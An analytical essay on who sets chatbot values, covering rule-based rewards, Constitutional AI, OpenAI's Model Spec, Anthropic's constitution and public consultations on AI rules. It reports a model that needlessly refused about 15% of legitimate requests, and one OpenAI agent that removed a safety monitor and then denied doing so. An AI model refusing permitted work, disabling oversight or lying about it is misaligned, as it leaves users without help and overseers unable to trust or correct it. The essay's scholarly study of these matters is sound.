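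During training, the researchers averaged the scores for all the rules and added the result to the preference score. This gave every rule equal weight, so threatening a user lowered the chatbot's score no more than recommending a stock did. Before adding the two scores, the researchers rescaled them because the two reward models produced numbers in different ranges. The rescaling also helped determine how much a high preference score could offset rule-breaking.

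Protecting the raters' welfare also affected the result. Glaese and colleagues limited how much data they collected on distressing subjects and let raters skip tasks without penalty. Training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The researchers thought this was partly because they had less data and partly because web searches turned up convincing support for bad answers.

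Few readers of "Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements" could have thought that raters wrote the model's rules. The abstract describes the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and also explains that raters were asked about rules "the agent should follow". The paper prints the full list in an appendix, with the sources for each rule, and warns that the list would need substantial expansion before real use.

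### Rules that a language model applies

In its February 2023 post, OpenAI named "rule based rewards" and Constitutional AI as outside advances it was building on. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by OpenAI's own researchers Mu, Helyar and colleagues, later described a method that used separate rules, as Sparrow had, but used a language model to check whether they were followed.

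Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid several problems with human safety ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect and go out of date when the policy changes. They also wrote that raters given vague instructions may fall back on "personal biases". In one experiment, some raters ranking replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

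Those raters seem to have been trying to help and to have forgotten that the user might live abroad. They were probably not expressing a moral view that other people reject. But the example shows that raters' backgrounds can influence a model on points the guidelines don't cover, and that the developer may treat this influence as a fault to correct.

The method has several parts:

1. **The policy.** This sorts requests into categories and gives the right type of response for each. The chatbot may comply, refuse briefly, or refuse with more care, as when it acknowledges the feelings of someone asking about ways to harm themselves.
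2. **Propositions.** These are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules specify which combinations are ideal, which are acceptable and which are not.
3. **The grader.** A language model reads the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
4. **The total reward.** The training algorithm adds the grader's findings to the score from an ordinary reward model.

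In symbols, the total reward for an answer is

total = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here r is the reward model's score, based on human comparisons of how helpful answers are. Each φ is a feature of the answer, such as the probability that it is judgmental, and each w is that feature's weight. The number of features ranged from 18 to 23, depending on the type of response.

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write answers with known strengths and faults, then ranked the answers according to the policy. They adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer scored at least one point more than each worse one.

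Suppose a user asks for a malicious computer program, which the policy says to refuse briefly. The numbers below are made up, but they follow the same procedure:

| Answer | Reward model's score | Adjustment from the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the program | 0.6 | −2.0 for forbidden content | −1.4 |
| Refuses and scolds the user | 0.4 | +1.0 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language | −0.1 |
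| Refuses briefly | 0.5 | +1.0 for refusing | 1.5 |

The reward model barely distinguishes the three answers and scores the program slightly higher than the others. These scores are realistic because the researchers trained the model on comparisons that contained no unsafe requests, and it could not separate good refusals from forbidden content. The rules account for nearly all the difference between the answers. If OpenAI decided to favor scolding, it could change the ranking and fit new weights in a couple of minutes on a laptop. With human raters, it would have to explain the new rule to them and might have to discard old data.

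The method still needed some human labels, so the researchers labelled 518 answers themselves and used them to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader then matched their labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest only 43.8%. OpenAI had checked human raters against its researchers' judgments in the same way in 2020 and 2022.

### What the scores compare

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. One learned only from comparisons about helpfulness. The second also learned from human ratings on safety, by raters who had spent several months labelling similar prompts. The third used the rules. Researchers then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

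| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Avoided needless refusals | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages, a and b, as 2ab/(a + b), which weights them equally and penalises a model that does badly on either. The headline result is an F1 score of 97.1 for the rules, against 91.7 for human feedback.

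But the model trained on human safety ratings was the safest of the three. It lost because it refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. Its F1 score was also lower than that of the model with no safety training. With a simple weighted average in place of F1, the model trained on human ratings would score higher than the one trained on rules if safety counted for more than about 82% of the total. Choosing F1 therefore meant making a normative choice about how much a needless refusal matters compared with an unsafe answer.

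The excessive refusals may not reflect the raters' values either. The first model the researchers trained on human safety data refused every legitimate request in the test. They traced this to their own instructions, which had told raters to collect varied answers but hadn't said how often to include a bad refusal of a harmless request. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with such an example, so the reward model was trained on far more good refusals than bad ones. The researchers added examples by hand and trained the model again, and the figures in the table come from this corrected version. Some of its remaining excessive refusals could have the same cause.

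### Whether replaceable raters were never the source

A list of rules and a grader did the raters' job and scored higher. This might suggest that the raters were never the source of the model's values, and were perhaps only an expensive way of reproducing OpenAI's policy.

The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the score measures how well a model fits the developer's policy. In the human evaluation, members of the research team who knew the policy extremely well decided what kind of response each prompt needed. A model that perfectly expressed the raters' considered views would get a low score if those views differed from the policy.

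The gap between the scores may even be evidence that raters added something of their own. If they had only passed on the policy, the model trained on their ratings should have behaved much like the one trained on the rules. Some of the difference came from how the researchers assembled the data, but the hotline example suggests that some also came from the raters. OpenAI could remove what the raters had added because it didn't want it, but that doesn't mean they had added nothing.

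The rules also covered a small part of what a chatbot does. The experiments dealt only with erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The reward model still relied on human comparisons for everything else, and for how helpful an answer was within those subjects. When the researchers removed the reward model's score from the safety prompts and used the rules alone, the chatbot refused slightly more of the requests it should have answered. Mu and colleagues expected rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks such as composing a good essay, and suggested leaving qualities like overall coherence to human raters.

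The grader also uses its own judgment when it applies the rules. Under this method, a language model decides whether "I'd urge you to think about who this could hurt" is judgmental, using what it has learned from human writing. Mu and colleagues warned that moving safety feedback from people to language models could magnify the models' biases. The problem has remained as such graders have become common. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports guidance from Google that they can favour longer answers, change their verdicts when the options are reordered, and miss unsafe outputs. Narrow yes-or-no questions probably leave less room for these errors than asking which answer is better overall.

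On these safety questions, at least, OpenAI treated raters as a means of applying its policy and was willing to replace them with something cheaper that applied it more closely. That makes sense if raters extend the developer's judgment. If they had authority of their own, closer agreement with OpenAI would not justify replacing them.

For their experiment, Mu and colleagues assumed that "relevant stakeholders" had already deliberated and produced a policy, and wrote that the details of designing it were out of scope. This is a reasonable limit for an engineering paper, but it leaves out most of the normative choices. For example, their sample policy lets the chatbot write a story whose main character commits suicide and has it refuse to insult Americans. Someone has to make such choices before the raters, the grader and the weights are used.

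The new method is also a small test of whether the words "human feedback" were hiding the developer's authority. Mu and colleagues call their approach "AI feedback", which drops the misleading word "human", and it gives the developer more control over the details than it had with raters. But outsiders still learned little about ChatGPT's real rules, because the policy in the paper was only an example and, as the researchers stated, did not reflect any real content policy. To disclose their rules, developers had to publish them. OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it has published its guidance, and Anthropic has published the constitution it uses to train its models.

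## Published constitutions and the Model Spec

In December 2022, Anthropic published a way to train a helpful and harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote a short list of principles and had a language model apply them. They chose the word "constitutional" partly to emphasize that developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles to govern" an AI system, even if the principles stay hidden or implicit. Here a developer comes close to saying that authority over models' values lies with developers.

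OpenAI followed in May 2024 with the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Both companies have since rewritten their documents, and both have asked members of the public what should be in them.

### Replacing the harmlessness labels

Constitutional AI first has a model correct its own answers, then puts it through a version of RLHF in which a language model compares answers for harm:

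1. A model that has learned from human feedback only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random, and the model criticises its own answer by that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism. It can repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with different principles.
4. The researchers train a language model to imitate the final rewrites.
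5. This new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle.
6. The researchers mix these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model on both, and finish with reinforcement learning.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then ask it to identify anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal" in its answer. The model replies that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and writes a new answer advising against it.

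People still contributed a good deal. Raters' comparisons were used to train the first model to be helpful and supplied the helpfulness half of the final reward model. Crowdworkers had written harmful prompts in earlier experiments, and they judged the finished assistants. The abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight, which is true of harmlessness but not of the whole assistant.

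The list had roughly ten principles. Bai and colleagues said they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way" for research purposes, and that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. So by their own account, a few researchers decided what counted as harm, and they didn't think this was a good way to govern a real product.

### What a short list can reveal

Bai and colleagues set out their principles in ten sentences partly so that anyone could read what training aimed for. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, which developers often keep private. They argued that even published labels reveal little about the aims of training, because nobody can feasibly understand or summarise the combined effect of so many.

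Bai and colleagues suggested that labels are opaque, and later work partly supports them. Movva and colleagues could put into words only a small part of what raters rewarded in Anthropic's published comparisons, but they did much better with LMArena's votes.

A short list of principles also leaves out a lot. Anthropic's earlier assistant learned from a little over 40,000 comparisons for harmlessness. Each comparison has two possible outcomes and so carries at most one bit of information, for a total of at most a little over 40,000 bits. Ten sentences of 25 words come to roughly 1,500 characters, or 1,500 bits, since English carries about one bit per character. This rough calculation suggests that the principles can't contain everything the labels did. The rest has to come from what the language model learned elsewhere, including the meaning of "unethical", which no researcher wrote down.

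Bai and colleagues warned that handing supervision to AI automates decisions further and may well obscure them, which is partly why they had the model write out its reasoning. Written principles make the developer's general aims easier to see, but they don't show how a model will interpret those principles, just as OpenAI's early guidelines on summaries didn't contain everything its raters learned in the chat room.

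The researchers checked the AI judge much as OpenAI had checked its raters. They wrote 438 pairs of answers, decided which answer in each pair was better, and measured how often language models agreed with their choices. The results suggested that larger models would soon match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons.

Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm, but the researchers had also influenced that comparison. Anthropic's earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The researchers wanted an assistant that explains its objections instead, so they told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Many people would do so anyway, but the instruction makes it hard to tell whether the new assistant was closer to what people wanted or to what the researchers wanted.

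### From raters' guidelines to training material

OpenAI said in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) that it intended the first Model Spec as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" (raters) working on RLHF. In 2023 it had published only the political part of its reviewer guidelines, so the Model Spec was a much fuller account of the standard it wanted raters to apply.

One example shows how far that standard could differ from a rater's own. A user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model mentions the scientific consensus. When the user repeats the claim, the model in OpenAI's ideal reply says that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade anyone. OpenAI labeled another reply, which refused to endorse the claim and called it a misconception, as non-ideal. A rater who thinks chatbots should stand by the facts would have had to give a lower rating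 to the reply they preferred.

OpenAI evidently had doubts about the principle "Don't try to change anyone's mind", because it asked for feedback on it in particular. The public had two weeks to comment on the draft. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI wanted its models not to tell people what they seem to want to hear. The two rules don't strictly contradict each other, but a rater might well judge the flat-Earth replies differently under the later one.

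In 2024 OpenAI also said it would explore how far models could learn directly from the Spec. That December it described a method called deliberative alignment, which does this for safety rules:

- A model receives the rules along with a prompt, reasons about how they apply, and then answers.
- A second model, which can also see the rules, scores the results, and the researchers keep the good ones.
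- The researchers remove the rules from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules itself.
- In a final round of reinforcement learning, a model that can see the rules scores new answers.

None of these steps requires raters to compare answers. The model is trained on the developer's text and graded against it, which extends the idea behind OpenAI's rule-based rewards.

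### Who can overrule whom

The Spec is more than a list of things to refuse. Its central part, the chain of command, determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict. The levels below come from the October 2025 version, in which OpenAI (2025) reserved the word "developer" for businesses that build on its models:

| Level | Who sets the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
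| Root | OpenAI | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec, in detailed policies or in messages it adds to conversations | Root rules, or OpenAI's own messages |
| Developer | Business customers, with some defaults from OpenAI | The levels above |
| User | Users, with defaults from OpenAI on matters such as truthfulness | The levels above, and explicit requests in the case of defaults |
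| Guideline | OpenAI, for matters such as tone | Any instruction above, or even a hint from the user |

Raters don't appear in the table. Whatever influence they have on the model, OpenAI gives them no standing to overrule a rule.

Users have some authority over how OpenAI's models behave. If someone asks the model to talk like a pirate, it may swear, although the default is not to. If someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write one without first demanding an ethical justification. But OpenAI determines which decisions are left to others.

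OpenAI defends this arrangement as a form of restraint. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

This is a good reason to leave many choices to users, but OpenAI still makes the rest. Someone who believes tobacco companies do great harm may think a model should say so, but OpenAI has decided it shouldn't. The root rules are a clearer case. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a root-level section that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. A lonely user who wants that kind of companion can't switch the rule off. Many people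 would support the rule, but OpenAI chose it. OpenAI itself writes that the meaning of "helpful and safe" is the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making".

### Who writes the Spec

OpenAI's March 2026 account is the most detailed description of how the company produces its rules. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have contributed text, and many more have given input from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates. Outsiders can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes, but everyone with a stated power to approve changes works for the company.

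OpenAI says much of the Model Spec's text restates existing work on behaviour, safety and policy in simpler language. That makes it hard to name an author for any particular rule. Critics who picture a few executives choosing a chatbot's values may therefore be wrong about the process, even if they are right that it happens inside the company.

OpenAI also states a goal that raters would be unlikely to bring to the job. The first draft of the Model Spec listed "Reflect well on OpenAI" among its three objectives. The corresponding goal in the October 2025 version was to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm", and the March 2026 account keeps a shorter form of it. OpenAI says the preamble containing this goal isn't a direct instruction to the model but should help resolve ambiguities in how the rules apply. The company's interests can therefore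 affect how a model treats a borderline request.

OpenAI's goal of avoiding legal and reputational harm often protects other people too, since every company has to obey the law and a chatbot that embarrasses its maker has often treated somebody badly. But a frank answer about a powerful politician could be good for the user and bad for OpenAI's reputation. If a rater marks such an answer down because the guidelines favour caution, it would be misleading to describe the result only as a human preference. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the goal where critics can quote it.

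OpenAI admits that the Model Spec is not a full account of its training or of "every internal policy distinction", but says the published version is fully consistent with what it intends. Outsiders can't check this claim without seeing the internal policies. They also can't always see the messages that OpenAI adds to conversations, although it promises never to use those messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

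The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as organised around five values, starting with "faithfulness to human intent". The InstructGPT abstract used the phrase "human intent" in 2022 without saying whose intent it was. OpenAI now addresses that question. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Business customers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the business customer.

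Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had removed sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious" while describing the cuts as style guidance. Whether a model should love humanity is hardly a question of style, and OpenAI's description made a choice about values look like an editorial one.

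### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces the document as "Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior" and says that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. The constitution is much longer than the 2022 principles, which were short instructions for comparing answers, and it explains the company's reasons. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned these reasons will cope better with situations nobody foresaw.

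Anthropic's constitution has a named main author, unlike the Model Spec. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the constitution. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote substantial parts, and other staff contributed. Anthropic also asked earlier Claude models for comments.

Anthropic addresses its own authority directly. It asks Claude to trust the company more than business customers or users, but not to obey it blindly, and to refuse its clearly unethical requests. Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say when people disagree about how to oversee or correct Claude for safety. The company justifies this on the grounds that current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that it is especially wise.

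That is a fairly good argument about responsibility. Somebody has to be able to correct a model, and a company that will be legally liable for it is an obvious candidate. The argument is a weaker defence of the rest of the document, because being legally answerable for what Claude does may not give Anthropic any special claim to decide how warm, blunt or politically reticent Claude should be.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI, which mostly writes rules of action, with Anthropic, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. The difference affects how much of the developer's authority a reader can see. A reader can apply a rule to a request, work out what the model ought to do, and object. A virtue such as honesty or care leaves more to the model's judgment, so the reader may agree with every word and still be surprised by the result. OpenAI defends its approach on these grounds, writing that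 if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would settle the limits and people couldn't debate them. But detailed rules fail in cases that their writers didn't foresee, and in the October 2026 revision OpenAI replaced much of its detail with broader values.

### Getting a model to adopt what the document says

A developer may have full control over a document and much less over the model. OpenAI has said in several versions of the Spec that its models don't yet fully follow it. The March 2026 account explains why:

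- Training may lag behind the text. OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do.
- Training can teach something inconsistent with the Spec by accident.
- No training process covers every situation that users will create.
- A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

OpenAI says deliberative alignment helps with these problems but doesn't solve them. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that models followed the document significantly better than the best system from the previous May, and attributed most of the gain to better training and some to changes in the rules. Yet a week before the October 2026 update, as Constantin notes, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Nobody at OpenAI chose that behaviour, and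 the denial went against honesty, which is one of the five values.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) offers similar evidence. It used older Claude models to test which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Training a model on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Teaching it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better, and its own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behave well also helped.

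So a constitution can change a model's behaviour, and dismissing these texts as public relations would be too cynical. But the effect depends on the training method. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

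The documents therefore leave little doubt that the claim about location holds for the values developers try to instil, but it doesn't hold for everything their models say. A reader who infers the company's values from each odd reply, such as InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin, will often be wrong.

OpenAI treats accidental departures from the Spec as serious bugs and says it fixes them by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. If a model drifts and the company likes the result, it can therefore rewrite the Spec to match. To readers of the new version, behaviour that began as an accident would look like deliberate policy.

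### Asking the public

Both companies have tried to let other people help write the rules. In each case, the participants' authority depended on who set the questions and what happened to the answers.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to use Polis, an online platform on which people vote on one another's statements. The organisers wrote a few initial statements. The participants contributed 1,127 of their own and cast 38,252 votes on questions such as whether an AI should always tell the truth.

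Participants could raise subjects the organisers hadn't thought of, but the organisers decided how to use their statements. They removed statements they considered irrelevant, hateful, duplicated or technically infeasible. They kept those with broad support across the two main groups of opinion, then merged and reworded them so that a model could use them. A statement that sharply divided people was unlikely to be kept. This avoids imposing one side's view but leaves contested questions to the model's default behaviour.

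About half of the resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics and seemed equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The research changed Anthropic's products only slightly. Anthropic decided which of the public's principles to adopt, and when it released the Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research.

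OpenAI's survey was more international but gave people less control over the subject. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. All of them could read English.

Participants didn't read the Spec. OpenAI selected the prompts, and a follow-up to the survey, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), lists the 12 principles in the Spec that the prompts were designed to cover, including expressing uncertainty, being empathetic and not responding with erotica or gore. OpenAI picked these principles because people might reasonably disagree about them. Participants could say how a model should answer a question about universal basic income, but nobody asked them whether protecting OpenAI's reputation should be a goal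 or who should approve changes to the Spec.

To find out whether people agreed with the Spec, the researchers had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The figure is encouraging, but it measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement could come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would have helped test this.

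Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher, or in another version of the procedure a language model, turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the survey, gives three outcomes:

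| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Reworded the rule to allow it whatever the topic, politician or party |
| Political content tailored to individuals or groups | Many wanted more of it | Declined, because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred it until further research and product work |

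OpenAI adopted a clarification but rejected or postponed the more consequential changes. It had said in advance that proposals would be less likely to succeed the higher they reached in the chain of command. In its notes on the September 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI mentions clearer language and "several other improvements" from the public input.

OpenAI may still have been right to refuse. Participants judged single conversations, and someone who enjoys a targeted political message may not have considered what happens when a campaign sends out ten million of them. The reviewers could consider that, along with problems such as whether a model can tell an adult from a child. Most public consultations, unlike referendums, don't require the organizer to adopt the public's view. But people who can only advise don't hold authority in Coyne's sense, since they only provide evidence for the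 company to weigh.

Even combining individual answers into a common view involves choices. In one of the survey's prompts, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone that didn't scold. Hitzig and colleagues used a language model and human review to reduce such lists to at most four compatible criteria, and neither of these two preferences appears in the condensed list. Under that list, the model should warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders, and not encourage job advertisements for men only. This would probably make a good answer, but someone who saw only the condensed list wouldn't know that participants had disagreed about whether a chatbot should moralise.

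Hitzig and colleagues say that the criteria represent the participants and not OpenAI, and they released the full set of about 15,000 so that others could combine them differently. OpenAI also acknowledged that it never asked participants whether the final amendments matched what they had meant, and that a process with so many automated parts may not confer enough legitimacy.

### Whether publication answers the charge

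People who think publishing these documents answers the charge can point out that OpenAI and Anthropic now say publicly that they write the rules and train models to follow them. It would be hard to read either document and conclude that raters had chosen a chatbot's values.

Publishing the guidelines also lets outsiders tell, as OpenAI says, whether a behaviour they dislike is intended or a mistake. In 2023, users who objected to ChatGPT's politics could only guess. Because OpenAI publishes a list of changes with its updates, Mowshowitz could see that a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions had moved from root level, where nobody could override it, to user level. A company with private guidelines could have made the same change without outsiders knowing.

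Critics can answer that the documents and consultations prove their main point. The documents confirm, in more detail than any critic could have supplied, that developers decide what their models value, and the companies also chose which consultation results to adopt. OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 Spec that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behaviours are shaped, but only OpenAI's staff can approve that document. If the charge is that companies hold too much power over what chatbots value, describing that power clearly does not fix the problem.

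Both sides are right, because they are arguing about different claims. Publication is strong evidence that developers hold authority over their models' values, and strong evidence against the claim that they hide it, at least since 2024 and for people who read the documents or reports about them. It can't show what "human feedback" suggests to people who have read neither.

The documents also address only part of the charge. OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour the company wants, not how the company produces it. It does not cover who the raters are, what they had to do to get the job, or what happens when they disagree. The 2022 InstructGPT paper gives more information than the 2026 Model Spec about how much of a model's behaviour came from its raters.

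## Who has made the charge, who accepts it and who rejects it

Critics of RLHF often say that developers decide what raters should prefer, but far fewer say that the words "human feedback" hide this. Those who complain of concealment mostly blame vague talk of "alignment" and "human values" or companies' secrecy about how they train their models.

### Who decides what a label means

The argument about where authority lies is older than ChatGPT. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied people who label images for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures. They spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers. They found that annotators largely applied categories chosen by the client paying for the work, whereas earlier researchers had mostly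 blamed biased labels on the annotators' own prejudices.

In one project, annotators in Sofia sorted faces for a client building facial recognition software. The client told them to mark each face as male or female, assign an age group, and pick one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Nearly all the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and the list had no obvious category for many people from their home countries. Yet the annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked him a question about it. "Everything is clear!" he told the researchers. The company's founder said that when in doubt they would ask the client and "obey everything that they say".

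In Buenos Aires, a client asked a team to count the vehicles driving into a gas station and sort them into categories of the team's own choosing. The team settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added more categories as hard cases came up. Some workers were uneasy with this freedom, because the job was a trial for a large contract and they didn't know what the client expected. A quality analyst said they tried to guess "what the client would value the most".

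Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that then seem natural. Annotators who find the client's labels self-evident no longer notice that somebody chose them. The argument describes a kind of concealment, but it concerns the routine of the work rather than the phrase "human feedback", and the people who overlook the choice are mainly the workers.

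The explanation is hard to test because an annotator's objection to a label counts as evidence of imposition, while finding the label obvious counts as evidence that the imposition has worked. Some labels, such as "bus" for a picture of a bus, are obvious without anyone exercising power over the annotator. The face categories are better evidence because the client could have drawn them up in many ways. The researchers also chose companies with traditional management, partly because they expected a clear hierarchy to make decisions easier to trace. They may have seen more hierarchy than they would have on a website where strangers pick up small tasks.

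In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) apply a similar argument to chatbots. They say raters have an incentive to give the ratings they expect their mostly Western employers to want, even when the questions are deliberately vague. The gas station project fits this well. In 2022, Anthropic let its raters interpret "harmless" for themselves. If the argument holds generally, those raters had less independence than it seemed, because they would have tried to work out what Anthropic meant. But Anthropic's researchers frequently disagreed with them, so if the raters were guessing at the company's wishes, they often guessed wrong, and their guesses put something of their own into the data.

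Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a narrower claim about where developers' choices enter the process. They discuss reports that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They say the cause is unclear, but note that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers, which suggests "a clear selection effect". They call the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice". However, they class the problem of finding representative raters as "tractable", meaning that developers could address it while still using RLHF. They use "fundamental" for problems such as fitting one reward function to a society whose members disagree.

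### Vague words and missing information

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, come closer to the claim about concealment, but the word they object to is "alignment". They borrow "empty signifier" from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who used it for a word so vague that different groups can unite around it while each gives it its own meaning. Almost everyone can agree that AI should be aligned with human values until someone has to train a model and decide which values, and therefore whose, to use.

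Kirk and colleagues sort datasets partly by who defines the terms. In a "prescriptive" approach, the developer writes detailed guidelines and asks raters to follow them, while in a "descriptive" approach, the developer lets raters use their own interpretations. They classify OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT's reviewers as prescriptive and Anthropic's 2022 assistant as descriptive.

Kirk and colleagues think power can go unnoticed whether a developer's guidelines are detailed or loose. A developer that writes detailed guidelines imposes its own view and should explain how it reached that view. A developer that writes loose ones may leave a few American crowdworkers to decide for everybody, and Kirk and colleagues warn that this kind of dominance could be "even more dangerous when disguised". In this second case, the vague language hides how narrow the group of raters is, so this part of their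 complaint would hold even if the developer had no influence.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, compare AI companies with social media platforms, which presented themselves as neutral while deciding what billions of people would see. They argue that AI labs likewise claim to align their models with "human values", which leaves the companies to decide what the phrase means in practice. They also cite Varshney's argument that developers pass off their own unrepresentative values as universal. Of these critics, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale come closest to the claim about concealment, although they too object to the phrase "human values" and not to "human feedback".

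Their data give another reason to distrust the phrase. They analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter requested, and the 49% who did meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to voice unpopular views. These differences make it hard to call any single set of values "human values", whether it comes from raters or from a company.

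Lambert and colleagues are more concerned with what developers keep private. Developers have historically not released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, which hides how values enter the system. An outsider can look for faults in a closed chatbot by talking to it but can't do this with a private reward model, which the company may use again to train its next chatbot. Lambert and colleagues want companies to tell users which preferences a model is meant to have. They leave open whether professional raters follow their instructions or their "innate values", and the claim about location partly depends on the answer.

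Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues use the term "ethical opacity" for a similar complaint, that companies leave their criteria vague, don't normally say who produced the ratings, and keep changing their models without notice. Casper and colleagues list what developers should disclose, including how they selected and trained raters, how they chose the examples, and how they treated disagreement. The list doesn't specifically include the written guidelines or the people who set the policy. Their stated reason for asking about raters is that they might be "malicious, unrepresentative, or incapable", which is a worry about the raters and not the developer's authority. Miceli and colleagues ask for information more relevant to the charge, such as whose rationale lay behind the categories and who resolved discrepancies.

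Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues fault Anthropic for being too "hands-off" in 2022, when it declined to define its terms, but they also warn that RLHF imposes the values of the groups that design the models. A developer can't satisfy both criticisms by giving raters more or fewer instructions. They conclude that engineering alone can't solve the problem and that democratic institutions should take part through law and policy.

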